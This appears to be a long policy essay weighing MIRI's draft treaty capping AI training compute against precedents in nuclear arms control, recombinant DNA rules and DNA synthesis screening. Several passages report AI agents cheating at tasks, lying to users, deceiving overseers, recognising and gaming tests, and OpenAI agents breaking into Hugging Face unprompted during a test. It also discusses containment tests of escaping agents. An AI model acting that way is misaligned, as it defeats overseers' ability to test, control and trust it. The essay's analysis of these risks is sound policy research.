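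The idea of a treaty limit on computing power predates the MIRI draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contained a draft for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, when few people had written down concrete terms. The MIRI draft has fifteen articles, most with commentary. Scher and colleagues describe its numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise and acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it.

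### Limits on training and chips

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, through an enormous quantity of arithmetic. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They therefore limit the arithmetic:

- Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP.
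- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Further training of a model that existed before the treaty is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is lower than what companies were already using to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by then. People could keep using those models, because openly released ones can't be recalled. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for setting a limit below current practice, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

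Inspectors can't enforce a limit on computation unless they know where the computers are. The draft uses the H100, a specialised AI chip made by Nvidia, as its unit of measurement. Governments would have 120 days to find every linked group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and bring it into a declared facility. They would submit a register of the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners would need approval to move chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction.

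A university laboratory with two servers, each holding eight H100s, would have exactly 16 chips and fall outside the registration rule. A third server in the same building would bring the total to 24, and the university would have to declare the cluster. It would probably also have to move the chips to a monitored data centre, where its researchers could still use them remotely.

The time a cluster needs to complete a training run is

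t = C ÷ (n × e)

where *C* is the number of operations, *n* is the number of chips and *e* is the useful speed of each chip. Scher and colleagues assume low-precision arithmetic on chips that work at half their maximum speed, which makes *e* about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The laboratory's 16 chips would then take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. With 24 chips, it would take about five days and sixteen months. The third server adds much more supervision than danger, as tends to happen near any fixed limit. Owning only 16 chips wouldn't exempt the laboratory from the training rules either, and a run lasting much over a week would need the inspectors' approval.

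A commercial data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. Its owner could keep it and sell access to existing models, provided inspectors could confirm that nobody was training new ones on it.

### Inspectors, spies and a ban on research

A new Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections. It could station people in data centres, install tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity use and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that owners had described it truthfully. It could also make owners connect their chips with slower cables, which would hinder training more than running a finished model, because training requires chips to exchange much more data. Chips that inspectors couldn't check would have to stay off. Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring built into the chips might take another two to five years to develop.

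The treaty body would be new, but much of the work would resemble inspections that governments already carry out. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and that American slaughterhouses can't operate without government inspectors present. Each country could assign the domestic work to an existing agency.

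The research ban would be harder to fit into ordinary practice. Better training methods have reduced the arithmetic needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, the cluster size that inspectors had to worry about would shrink from 16 chips to

16 ÷ 3ⁿ

after *n* years. That is about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than a single chip after three. Inspectors would soon have to watch ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues don't think this would be acceptable even if it were possible, so they would prohibit research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train. They would also restrict work on more efficient AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

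Governments would enforce the research ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where former AI researchers work, placing auditors in some organisations and offering asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

If there were credible evidence that a state or anyone else, inside or outside the treaty, was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the data centres involved. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large AI clusters.

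### The four premises

Scher and colleagues argue that AI developers could create a catastrophe without meaning to. An automated process, rather than a programmer, sets a model's weights, and nobody can read them well enough to predict how the model will act in unfamiliar situations. The evidence for this premise is good. Current models sometimes cheat at tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had told them to.

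Criminal law deters poorly here because there is no wrongdoer when a machine causes the harm, so the draft applies the offence to an earlier act, starting a banned training run. A person decides to do that, and can weigh a likely punishment against the gain. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove intent, because the draft presumes that anyone training above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This makes the law much easier to enforce, but it also treats a careless laboratory like a reckless one.

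Scher and colleagues also believe that there may be no second attempt. Aviation regulators could learn from crashes because each one harmed relatively few people and investigators could examine the wreckage. An AI system capable of permanently taking power from people would leave no such opportunity, and they expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at that level of ability. This is still conjecture, supported largely by expert opinion. In a 2023 survey, for example, 38% of the AI researchers questioned gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Such surveys measure how worried researchers are. People have so far recovered from every known incident, including the Hugging Face break-in, but incidents of that size cannot prove that a much larger one would be irreversible.

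Testing is the usual way to find a dangerous defect before it does harm. But unlike an aircraft engine, a capable AI system might recognise a test and behave well in order to pass, hiding what it would do after release. The Hugging Face break-in showed that agents can reason about how a test works, and the laboratory experiments in Bengio and colleagues' report showed that models can deceive their overseers. This is good evidence that passing a test proves less than it seems to. It doesn't show that any system has hidden a harmful aim through a long trial and acted on it later, which deceptive alignment would require.

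The remaining premise is that competition makes developers careless with other people's safety. A company that slows down gives up a gain *g* and reduces the chance of disaster by only a small amount *d*, because its rivals carry on. It has a financial reason to slow down only when

d × f × L > g

where *L* is the total loss and *f* is the share that would fall on the company. Bankruptcy limits what a company can pay, so *f* is small for a large disaster, and even an executive who expects to die with everyone else may think that *d* is close to zero. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. Even Kapoor and Narayanan admitted after the break-in that they had trusted companies too much.

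Their example of self-driving cars still supports the other side, since the more careful company came out ahead. A national government could also restrain careless companies with its own laws, unless foreign rivals then took the lead. Scher and colleagues think they would. They estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries alone would hold for perhaps a couple of years.

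The case for the treaty depends most on irreversibility, the premise with the least evidence. Without it, the other premises describe products with unintended defects, unreliable tests and companies that cut corners, all of which ordinary regulators have dealt with before.

### The Baruch Plan

Scher and colleagues take their main model from nuclear arms control, where the first attempt failed. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American financier Bernard Baruch told a United Nations commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005) and proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority.

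Baruch adapted an American report written a few months earlier under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, that report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, so it could work only if the Soviet Union went along. Baruch added punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet government suspected that the plan would preserve the American monopoly. The LessWrong essay *you need to know about the baruch plan* describes a bargain in which the Soviets would accept intrusive inspections in return for a promise that the Americans would eventually give up their bombs. The two sides argued until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

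A later congressional study, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, treated the plan as an early, serious attempt at control whose failure could guide a new round of arms talks. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who reviewed the years 1944 to 1951 in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, found that even radical schemes for international control can get broad support.

The draft AI treaty avoids one of Baruch's mistakes, because the United States and China would stop at the same time and inspect each other from the start. China might still object that a freeze would preserve the American advantage in chips and existing models. The draft goes to the opposite extreme from Baruch's plan on the veto. The two countries would initially be the only members of its Executive Council, and both would have to agree to a surprise inspection, so either could block an inspection of itself.

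### The Atomic Energy Agency and the treaty it verifies

Governments settled for less than Baruch had wanted. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear power and check that states weren't diverting it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Under it, states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues copy this bargain in their AI treaty, which would let member states keep using advanced chips under supervision and take away other states' right to buy them.

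*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the IAEA with four other arrangements, covering American and Russian nuclear arms, chemical weapons, biological weapons and exports of sensitive goods. It concludes that strong powers of inspection were vital. But when the IAEA finds a violation, it can only report it to its members and the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can block action. Russia has used its veto there to protect Syria, which kept using chemical weapons after joining the treaty against them.

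An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and the agency's inspectors then confirmed the breach. Sanctions and negotiations led to a deal in 2015, under which Iran accepted limits and closer monitoring. IAEA reports showed Iran complying at first. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Iran gradually stopped complying. In June 2025, as Scher and colleagues note, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

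The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining, and North Korea built them after leaving. Four extra nuclear states is a respectable result for a treaty meant to slow the spread of weapons. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so by their standard an AI treaty with the same record would have failed.

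### What inspectors could count

Nuclear inspectors had physical objects to count. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors waited outside each other's former missile factories and could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the two sides shared the data that missiles transmitted during test flights. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals. Diplomats sometimes left out rules they couldn't verify. The 1963 test ban, for example, didn't cover underground explosions, which were difficult to detect.

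The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no formal inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it but ran a secret weapons programme called Biopreparat, which employed more than 50,000 people and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox. Other governments learned of the programme's scale from defectors in 1989 and 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, partly because a violator could still hide weapons work in legitimate facilities it did not have to declare.

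The draft's chip rules resemble the missile treaties because a large data centre needs heavy power lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. The research ban resembles the treaty on biological weapons because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, a new training method might need only a few people with ordinary computers.

Inspecting the AI model itself is harder still. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts nuclear treaties, where trained experts can check a physical measurement against an objective standard, with AI, where no comparable method can detect a harmful outcome in advance. The draft treaty's lead author acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that it is hard to distinguish harmless AI from dangerous AI. The treaty largely avoids this problem by limiting the scale of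 training, but officials would still face it when deciding which research to permit.

A treaty also depends on states being willing to accept inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found plausible similarities between verifying nuclear and AI treaties, including the need to protect secrets and to track dual-use goods across a whole country. It also judged that states were less willing to accept expensive inspections for AI, though this might change as the danger became more pressing. Established inspections can also end over unrelated disputes. Russia stopped inspections under the New START nuclear arms treaty in 2022, and later cited Western support for Ukraine when it suspended its participation.

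### Are chips like enriched uranium?

Narayanan and Kapoor object that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Scher and colleagues reply that advanced chips are the equivalent. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the special memory the chips need. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the plan is to control the hardware because software is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

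New chips would be easier to track than the ones already sold. Scher and colleagues estimate how fast hidden clusters could break the training limit and how soon governments might register them.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
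| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Very difficult |

The schedule is sensible, since most chips sit in a few large facilities and the most dangerous clusters come first. But it contradicts the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to find every cluster above 16 chips. The row for 1,000 chips is the most worrying, because a cluster of that size could exceed the limit in under two weeks and nobody is sure how easily inspectors could find it. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for 100 hidden clusters of 1,000 chips.

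Breaking the limit once wouldn't produce superintelligence. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need about four months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and by MIRI's count developers had already trained about 30 models above that level by 2025. Violators using 2025 methods would mostly be reproducing old models. The main danger is that better methods would let the same hidden chips train more capable models every year.

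Chips are therefore a bottleneck, but a weaker one than uranium. Physics largely determines how much uranium a simple bomb needs, while the number of chips needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that rivals catch up within months describes a world without strict chip controls, so it doesn't refute the plan. Their stronger objection, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, is that one breakthrough in cheap training could destabilise a system that depended on scarcity. Scher and colleagues share that fear, so they want to ban research into cheaper training.

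The chip rules also do little about misuse of the models people already have. Governments would still need the better defences that Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience. Scher and colleagues support such defences but doubt they would be enough against superintelligence, which might invent weapons that are cheap to use and almost impossible to stop.

### Surveillance and the concentration of power

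Narayanan and Kapoor fear that such controls would permanently expand the state's power over what people build, publish and study. They argue that governments didn't have to rebuild nuclear controls every few years, but each new digital technology could bring demands for more controls. The draft gives some grounds for this concern. It provides for monitoring researchers' employment and punishing forbidden research, and a footnote suggests that governments consider treating deliberate work on superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Scher and colleagues list the arms export rules that restricted encryption until 1996 among the legal models for controlling research, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite the same restrictions as an example of government overreach.

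Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse the treaty's powers, but they think the present course is more likely to end in tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest that shared international control, narrow legal powers and openness could limit abuse in the meantime. Their comparison works only for someone who expects superintelligence. Anyone who doubts it will arrive soon would compare the treaty with life today, and see a large loss of freedom with little in return.

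The treaty could also start a war. Members would agree not to treat a justified attack on a data centre as aggression, but non-members would have made no such agreement. MIRI answers that a government that understood the danger might attack anyway, and that written rules would at least require it to try other means first and explain itself publicly. Such rules may well restrain members, but they offer little reassurance about a nuclear power outside the treaty.

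### Waiting for better evidence

Scher and colleagues answer the charge that their premises are unproven by arguing that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to justify action. Governments take strict precautions in the nuclear industry against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to base policy on estimates like the 10% figure.

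Scher and colleagues have another argument that depends less on the exact probability. They think a treaty will become harder to enforce with each year of delay, as chips spread, governments build secret data centres and training gets cheaper. If companies trained an AI that could do most AI research, inspectors would have to monitor what existing models were doing as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues thought the models of August 2025 had not obviously reached that point, but models have improved considerably since then.

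In the earlier formula for the cost of waiting, a precaution cost *c* whether governments acted now or later. Suppose instead that it costs *c* now and *k* later. Even if the evidence were certain to arrive before a disaster, waiting would be cheaper only when

q × k < c

where *q* is the probability that the danger is real. At *q* = 10%, governments should wait if the later treaty would cost less than ten times as much, and act now if it would cost more or if delay would make a treaty impossible. The cost of the treaty today is large too, since it would halt much useful research and hurt the companies and investors who depend on it.

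Some steps are far less demanding than a treaty. MIRI suggests that the United States and China begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would also track chips within their own borders, set up secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of large training runs. These measures would make a later treaty easier to verify without committing either country to one, and people who favour ordinary regulation could support several of them.

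MIRI thinks the full treaty could become possible after a crisis or near miss, a wave of public support for regulating AI, or a better understanding of the dangers among policymakers. In Washington, a bill called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act proposes a ban. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that governments may prefer smaller steps that keep a halt possible. It advises against stopping at those steps, arguing that the danger is unlikely to become much clearer before it is too late.

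## Recombinant DNA and gene synthesis

MIRI doubts that anyone will settle how dangerous AI is before it is too late. Biologists faced a similar question about their own work in the 1970s, after they learned to join DNA from different species, and experiments largely answered it within five years. They feared an accident in which a harmless laboratory bacterium picked up a dangerous gene and escaped. Later, companies began selling DNA made to order, and officials began to worry about who was buying it. The same technology has therefore raised both of the concerns that people now argue about in AI, unintended harm and deliberate misuse.

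### The moratorium and Asilomar

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. The biologist Robert Pollack objected that the bacteria might infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 such work had become easy enough for many laboratories to attempt, and researchers asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. Berg led the study.

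*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until somebody had tried to evaluate the hazards. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would combine DNA from animal viruses with DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the method. The group had no legal authority and knew of nobody who had been hurt, but researchers seem to have complied.

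The pause lasted about seven months. It ended with a meeting at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). About 140 people attended, mostly biologists. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment, and not to do the most dangerous ones. Lawyers at the meeting warned that laboratories could be liable if anyone fell ill, which probably made some reluctant biologists more willing to accept rules. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda.

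The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* acknowledged that the new techniques had no practical application yet. This made caution easier, because few companies had money at stake and the people who would lose most from a delay were the ones proposing it.

### The 1976 guidelines

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of American biomedical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, the guidelines followed the conference's rules on containment. Physical containment had four levels, from ordinary good practice on an open bench (P1) to sealed cabinets behind airlocks (P4). Biological containment had three levels and relied on bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. A new body, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, advised the NIH on which levels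 an experiment needed.

For the middle level of biological containment, no more than one bacterium in 10⁸ was supposed to be able to keep the inserted DNA going in the outside world. Researchers could check this directly. If they test *n* cells and none survives, they can be 95% confident that the true survival rate is below about

3 ÷ n

So 300 million cells without a survivor would be enough, and a millilitre of dense culture holds more than that.

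The guidelines bound only researchers who took federal money. A university could lose its NIH grants for breaking them, but a private company could legally ignore them.

### Cambridge, Congress and the polyoma mice

The public became involved after the scientists had written their rules. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After months of study, a panel of residents recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills over the next two years. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission with authority over private companies too, the kind of dedicated institution that MIRI's supporters want for AI. Many biologists, including some who had called for the moratorium, lobbied against such laws.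 Kennedy withdrew support for his bill in 1977, citing new evidence, and Congress passed none of the bills.

Some of that evidence concerned the bacterium most laboratories used, a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which had lived in laboratories for decades and survived badly in the gut. Specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that adding foreign genes would not make K-12 cause an epidemic. Other work suggested that bacteria could take up and join foreign DNA on their own, so the new combinations were perhaps less novel than people had feared.

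Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then tested something close to the worst case. In a P4 laboratory, they put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into K-12 bacteria. Mice that swallowed or were injected with bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected. Some other arrangements of the DNA could infect mice when injected, but far less readily than the virus itself. Critics thought the researchers' supporters were too reassured by these results, which were strong evidence about one virus in one weakened host but much weaker evidence about other cases.

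The NIH loosened the guidelines at the end of 1978, and the health secretary, Joseph Califano, added more members of the public to the advisory committee at the same time. The NIH loosened them again in the following years, until most work with E. coli K-12 needed little more than ordinary good practice. In the early 1980s the committee considered making the guidelines voluntary and decided against it.

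Scientists pressed for the first restrictions on recombinant DNA research and then for their removal. They had an obvious interest in lifting them, but decades of routine work with *E. coli* K-12 have caused no known epidemic.

### The 1986 framework

By the mid-1980s companies wanted to sell genetically engineered products, and some wanted to release living organisms outdoors. Researchers in California planned to spray potato plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. The activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and in 1984 a federal judge blocked the trial. Companies wanted to know which officials could give them a dependable answer about whether they could proceed.

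The Reagan administration replied in June 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which created no new agency. It assigned drugs and food to the Food and Drug Administration, plants to the Department of Agriculture, and pesticides and many microbes to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agencies would work under existing laws and judge a product by its characteristics and intended use rather than by the method that produced it.

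Supporters of ordinary regulation expect this outcome for AI. But it came twelve years after the moratorium, and special rules had governed the research while scientists found out how dangerous it was. Those rules came about because a small group of specialists, not a safety movement of the kind MIRI wants, asked for them before any harm had occurred, and the agency that funded their grants agreed.

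### Controls on dangerous pathogens

The risk of misuse developed differently, because experiments cannot rule out that someone wants to start an epidemic. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by mail. Possessing them was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had obtained them. Andreessen's claim that every bad use of AI is already illegal would have been wrong if made about plague bacteria at the time.

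In 1996 Congress ordered controls on transfers of listed pathogens. In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. New laws then required laboratories holding listed pathogens to register and the FBI to check the people with access. The FBI eventually blamed an army scientist whose job involved working with anthrax, but he died before a trial. If the FBI was right, rules that keep outsiders away from pathogens would not have stopped him.

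These controls have only tightened, and remain contentious. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that scientists disagreed about a new policy on federally funded work with dangerous pathogens. Even some who wanted tighter rules feared that the policy's vague wording would make it harder to tell which studies the government would support.

### How a supplier screens a DNA order

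A list of pathogens is less useful once people can make the pathogens themselves. In 2002, researchers in New York announced that they had built poliovirus from DNA ordered from a company. In 2006, a British newspaper bought a fragment of the smallpox genome by mail order. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes how suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common way to check orders.

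The supplier's software compares the order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It slides a window of fixed length along the sequence, so an order of *N* letters contains

N − w + 1

overlapping stretches of *w* letters to check. Under the 2024 American rules the window was initially 200 letters, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains, which gives 801 stretches in an order of 1,000 letters. A 50-letter window gives 951 and can catch shorter dangerous pieces, but short stretches are also more likely to resemble something harmless. When the software finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use, and decide whether to fill the order. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to want part of a dangerous virus.

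For years all of this was voluntary. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, defended that approach, arguing that regulations are slow to write and hard to change as technology advances. Some responsible suppliers have since asked for a law. Gammack, who works in the industry, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and delays orders, and that a company that skips it may win the business. The same competitive pressure makes people doubt that AI developers will restrain themselves.

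AI can also weaken the check itself. Gammack warns that AI could redesign a sequence so that it keeps its dangerous function but no longer resembles anything in the databases.

### American and European rules in late 2026

The American government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Fear of AI helped make the policy stricter. President Biden's executive order on AI led the White House science office (OSTP) to issue the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), under which federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

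The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the terms. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) campaigns for a wider law but considers the system workable. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of 50 letters or more with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), confirm who the customer is, and keep records for at least eight years. The screening companies must report flagged orders directly to the authorities. Laboratory machines that print DNA must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible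 for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. The 1976 guidelines had the same gap. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in the journal *Science*, reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt welcomes the policy but worries that a buyer could split a dangerous sequence among several suppliers in pieces too short to trigger a check. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist, points out that the policy doesn't cover DNA printers already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly.

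How much the gaps matter depends on how easily a buyer can try elsewhere. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030 on behalf of the funder Sentinel Bio. More than 80% of suppliers should screen, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that exactly 80% screen and 90% of those catch a particular order. Then 72% of suppliers would stop it, and a buyer who tried *k* of them at random would find a willing one with probability

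1 − 0.72ᵏ

That is 28% with one attempt and 63% with three. Sentinel Bio therefore also aims to keep bad actors unsure which suppliers are lax. Reporting refused orders helps too, because each report gives the police a chance to find the buyer.

Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend compulsory screening to the rest of the American market. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains that the Senate bill would have the Commerce Department write the rules. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a June open letter calling for such a law. Most of the cost would fall on DNA suppliers, so the AI executives' support is little evidence of which rules they would accept for their own companies.

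An American law would still leave foreign suppliers uncovered, and ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and national governments must approve before it becomes law. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

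Governments got this far without a synthetic epidemic. But despite steady work by specialist groups and support from the industry, it took 24 years from the poliovirus experiment to reach a rule with penalties, and that rule still covers only some buyers.

### A trial with 153 novices

Screening would matter less if the laboratory work were too hard for amateurs. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models make it easier. They randomly assigned 153 people from around Boston with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks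 modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates is

(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.79

with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data therefore fit models that cut the success rate by three quarters, models that more than doubled it, and models that made no difference.

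So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They later pooled all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). People with models also got further through nearly every step and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

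Novices using AI do much better on computer-based tasks than in the lab. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. One explanation for the difference is that laboratory work depends on skills learned only by hand. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reviewed the trial's notebooks and chat transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) and found another explanation, bad advice from the models. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for the DNA task, only 29 ended up using both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The bad advice had probably stopped many of the other 31 before their manual skill mattered.

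Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. This is a reason to expect newer models to help novices more, but the researchers only checked the models' advice and didn't test novices in a laboratory again. Participants in the trial also received the equipment and materials, and none had to run the whole project from start to finish. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but it can't show whether current models do.

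### Could a similar experiment settle the AI dispute?

Recombinant DNA is an encouraging precedent because experiments showed that the hazard was smaller than many people had feared, and officials relaxed the rules accordingly. A comparable test of loss of control would involve giving a capable AI agent a chance to escape and observing whether it does.

AI researchers have advantages over Rowe and Martin. They can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point, study weaker models first, and disconnect the test computers from the internet. The arithmetic for bacteria also applies here. An agent that behaves well in 3,000 runs probably misbehaves in fewer than one run in 1,000, provided the runs resemble real use.

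That proviso was easier to meet with K-12, which could not recognise a test, whereas a capable model might. Cutting a model off from the outside world makes the test safer but also less like the conditions people worry about. The containment also has to hold against a model that can search for a way out. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test OpenAI was running.

Testing an AI model's containment may be more promising than testing its intentions. Developers could instruct an agent to break out of a closed system and see whether their controls stop it, much as biologists measured how many weakened bacteria survived. Good results would justify lighter rules for that agent and any others that are no more capable.

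Test results for one AI model wouldn't justify much confidence about its successors. The E. coli K-12 that biologists tested in the 1970s was still the same organism in the 1980s, so the NIH could build lasting rules on the results. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it the following February, and by November other researchers were reporting that newer models had stopped making some of the mistakes that had held the novices back.

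## Frontier AI laws in US states and the European Union

Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require developers to assess each new AI model themselves and disclose what they find, because models change too quickly for one set of experiments to settle how dangerous they are. Elected legislatures passed these laws in the normal way and mostly left enforcement to existing agencies, as people who hold the misuse view would expect. But the dangers developers must assess include an AI system escaping human control.

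### "Dual-use" in the 2023 executive order

American officials had already put that danger on a list with weapons and hacking in President Biden's executive order on AI, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that is good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. It gave three examples:

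- The model makes it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- It enables powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- It permits "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

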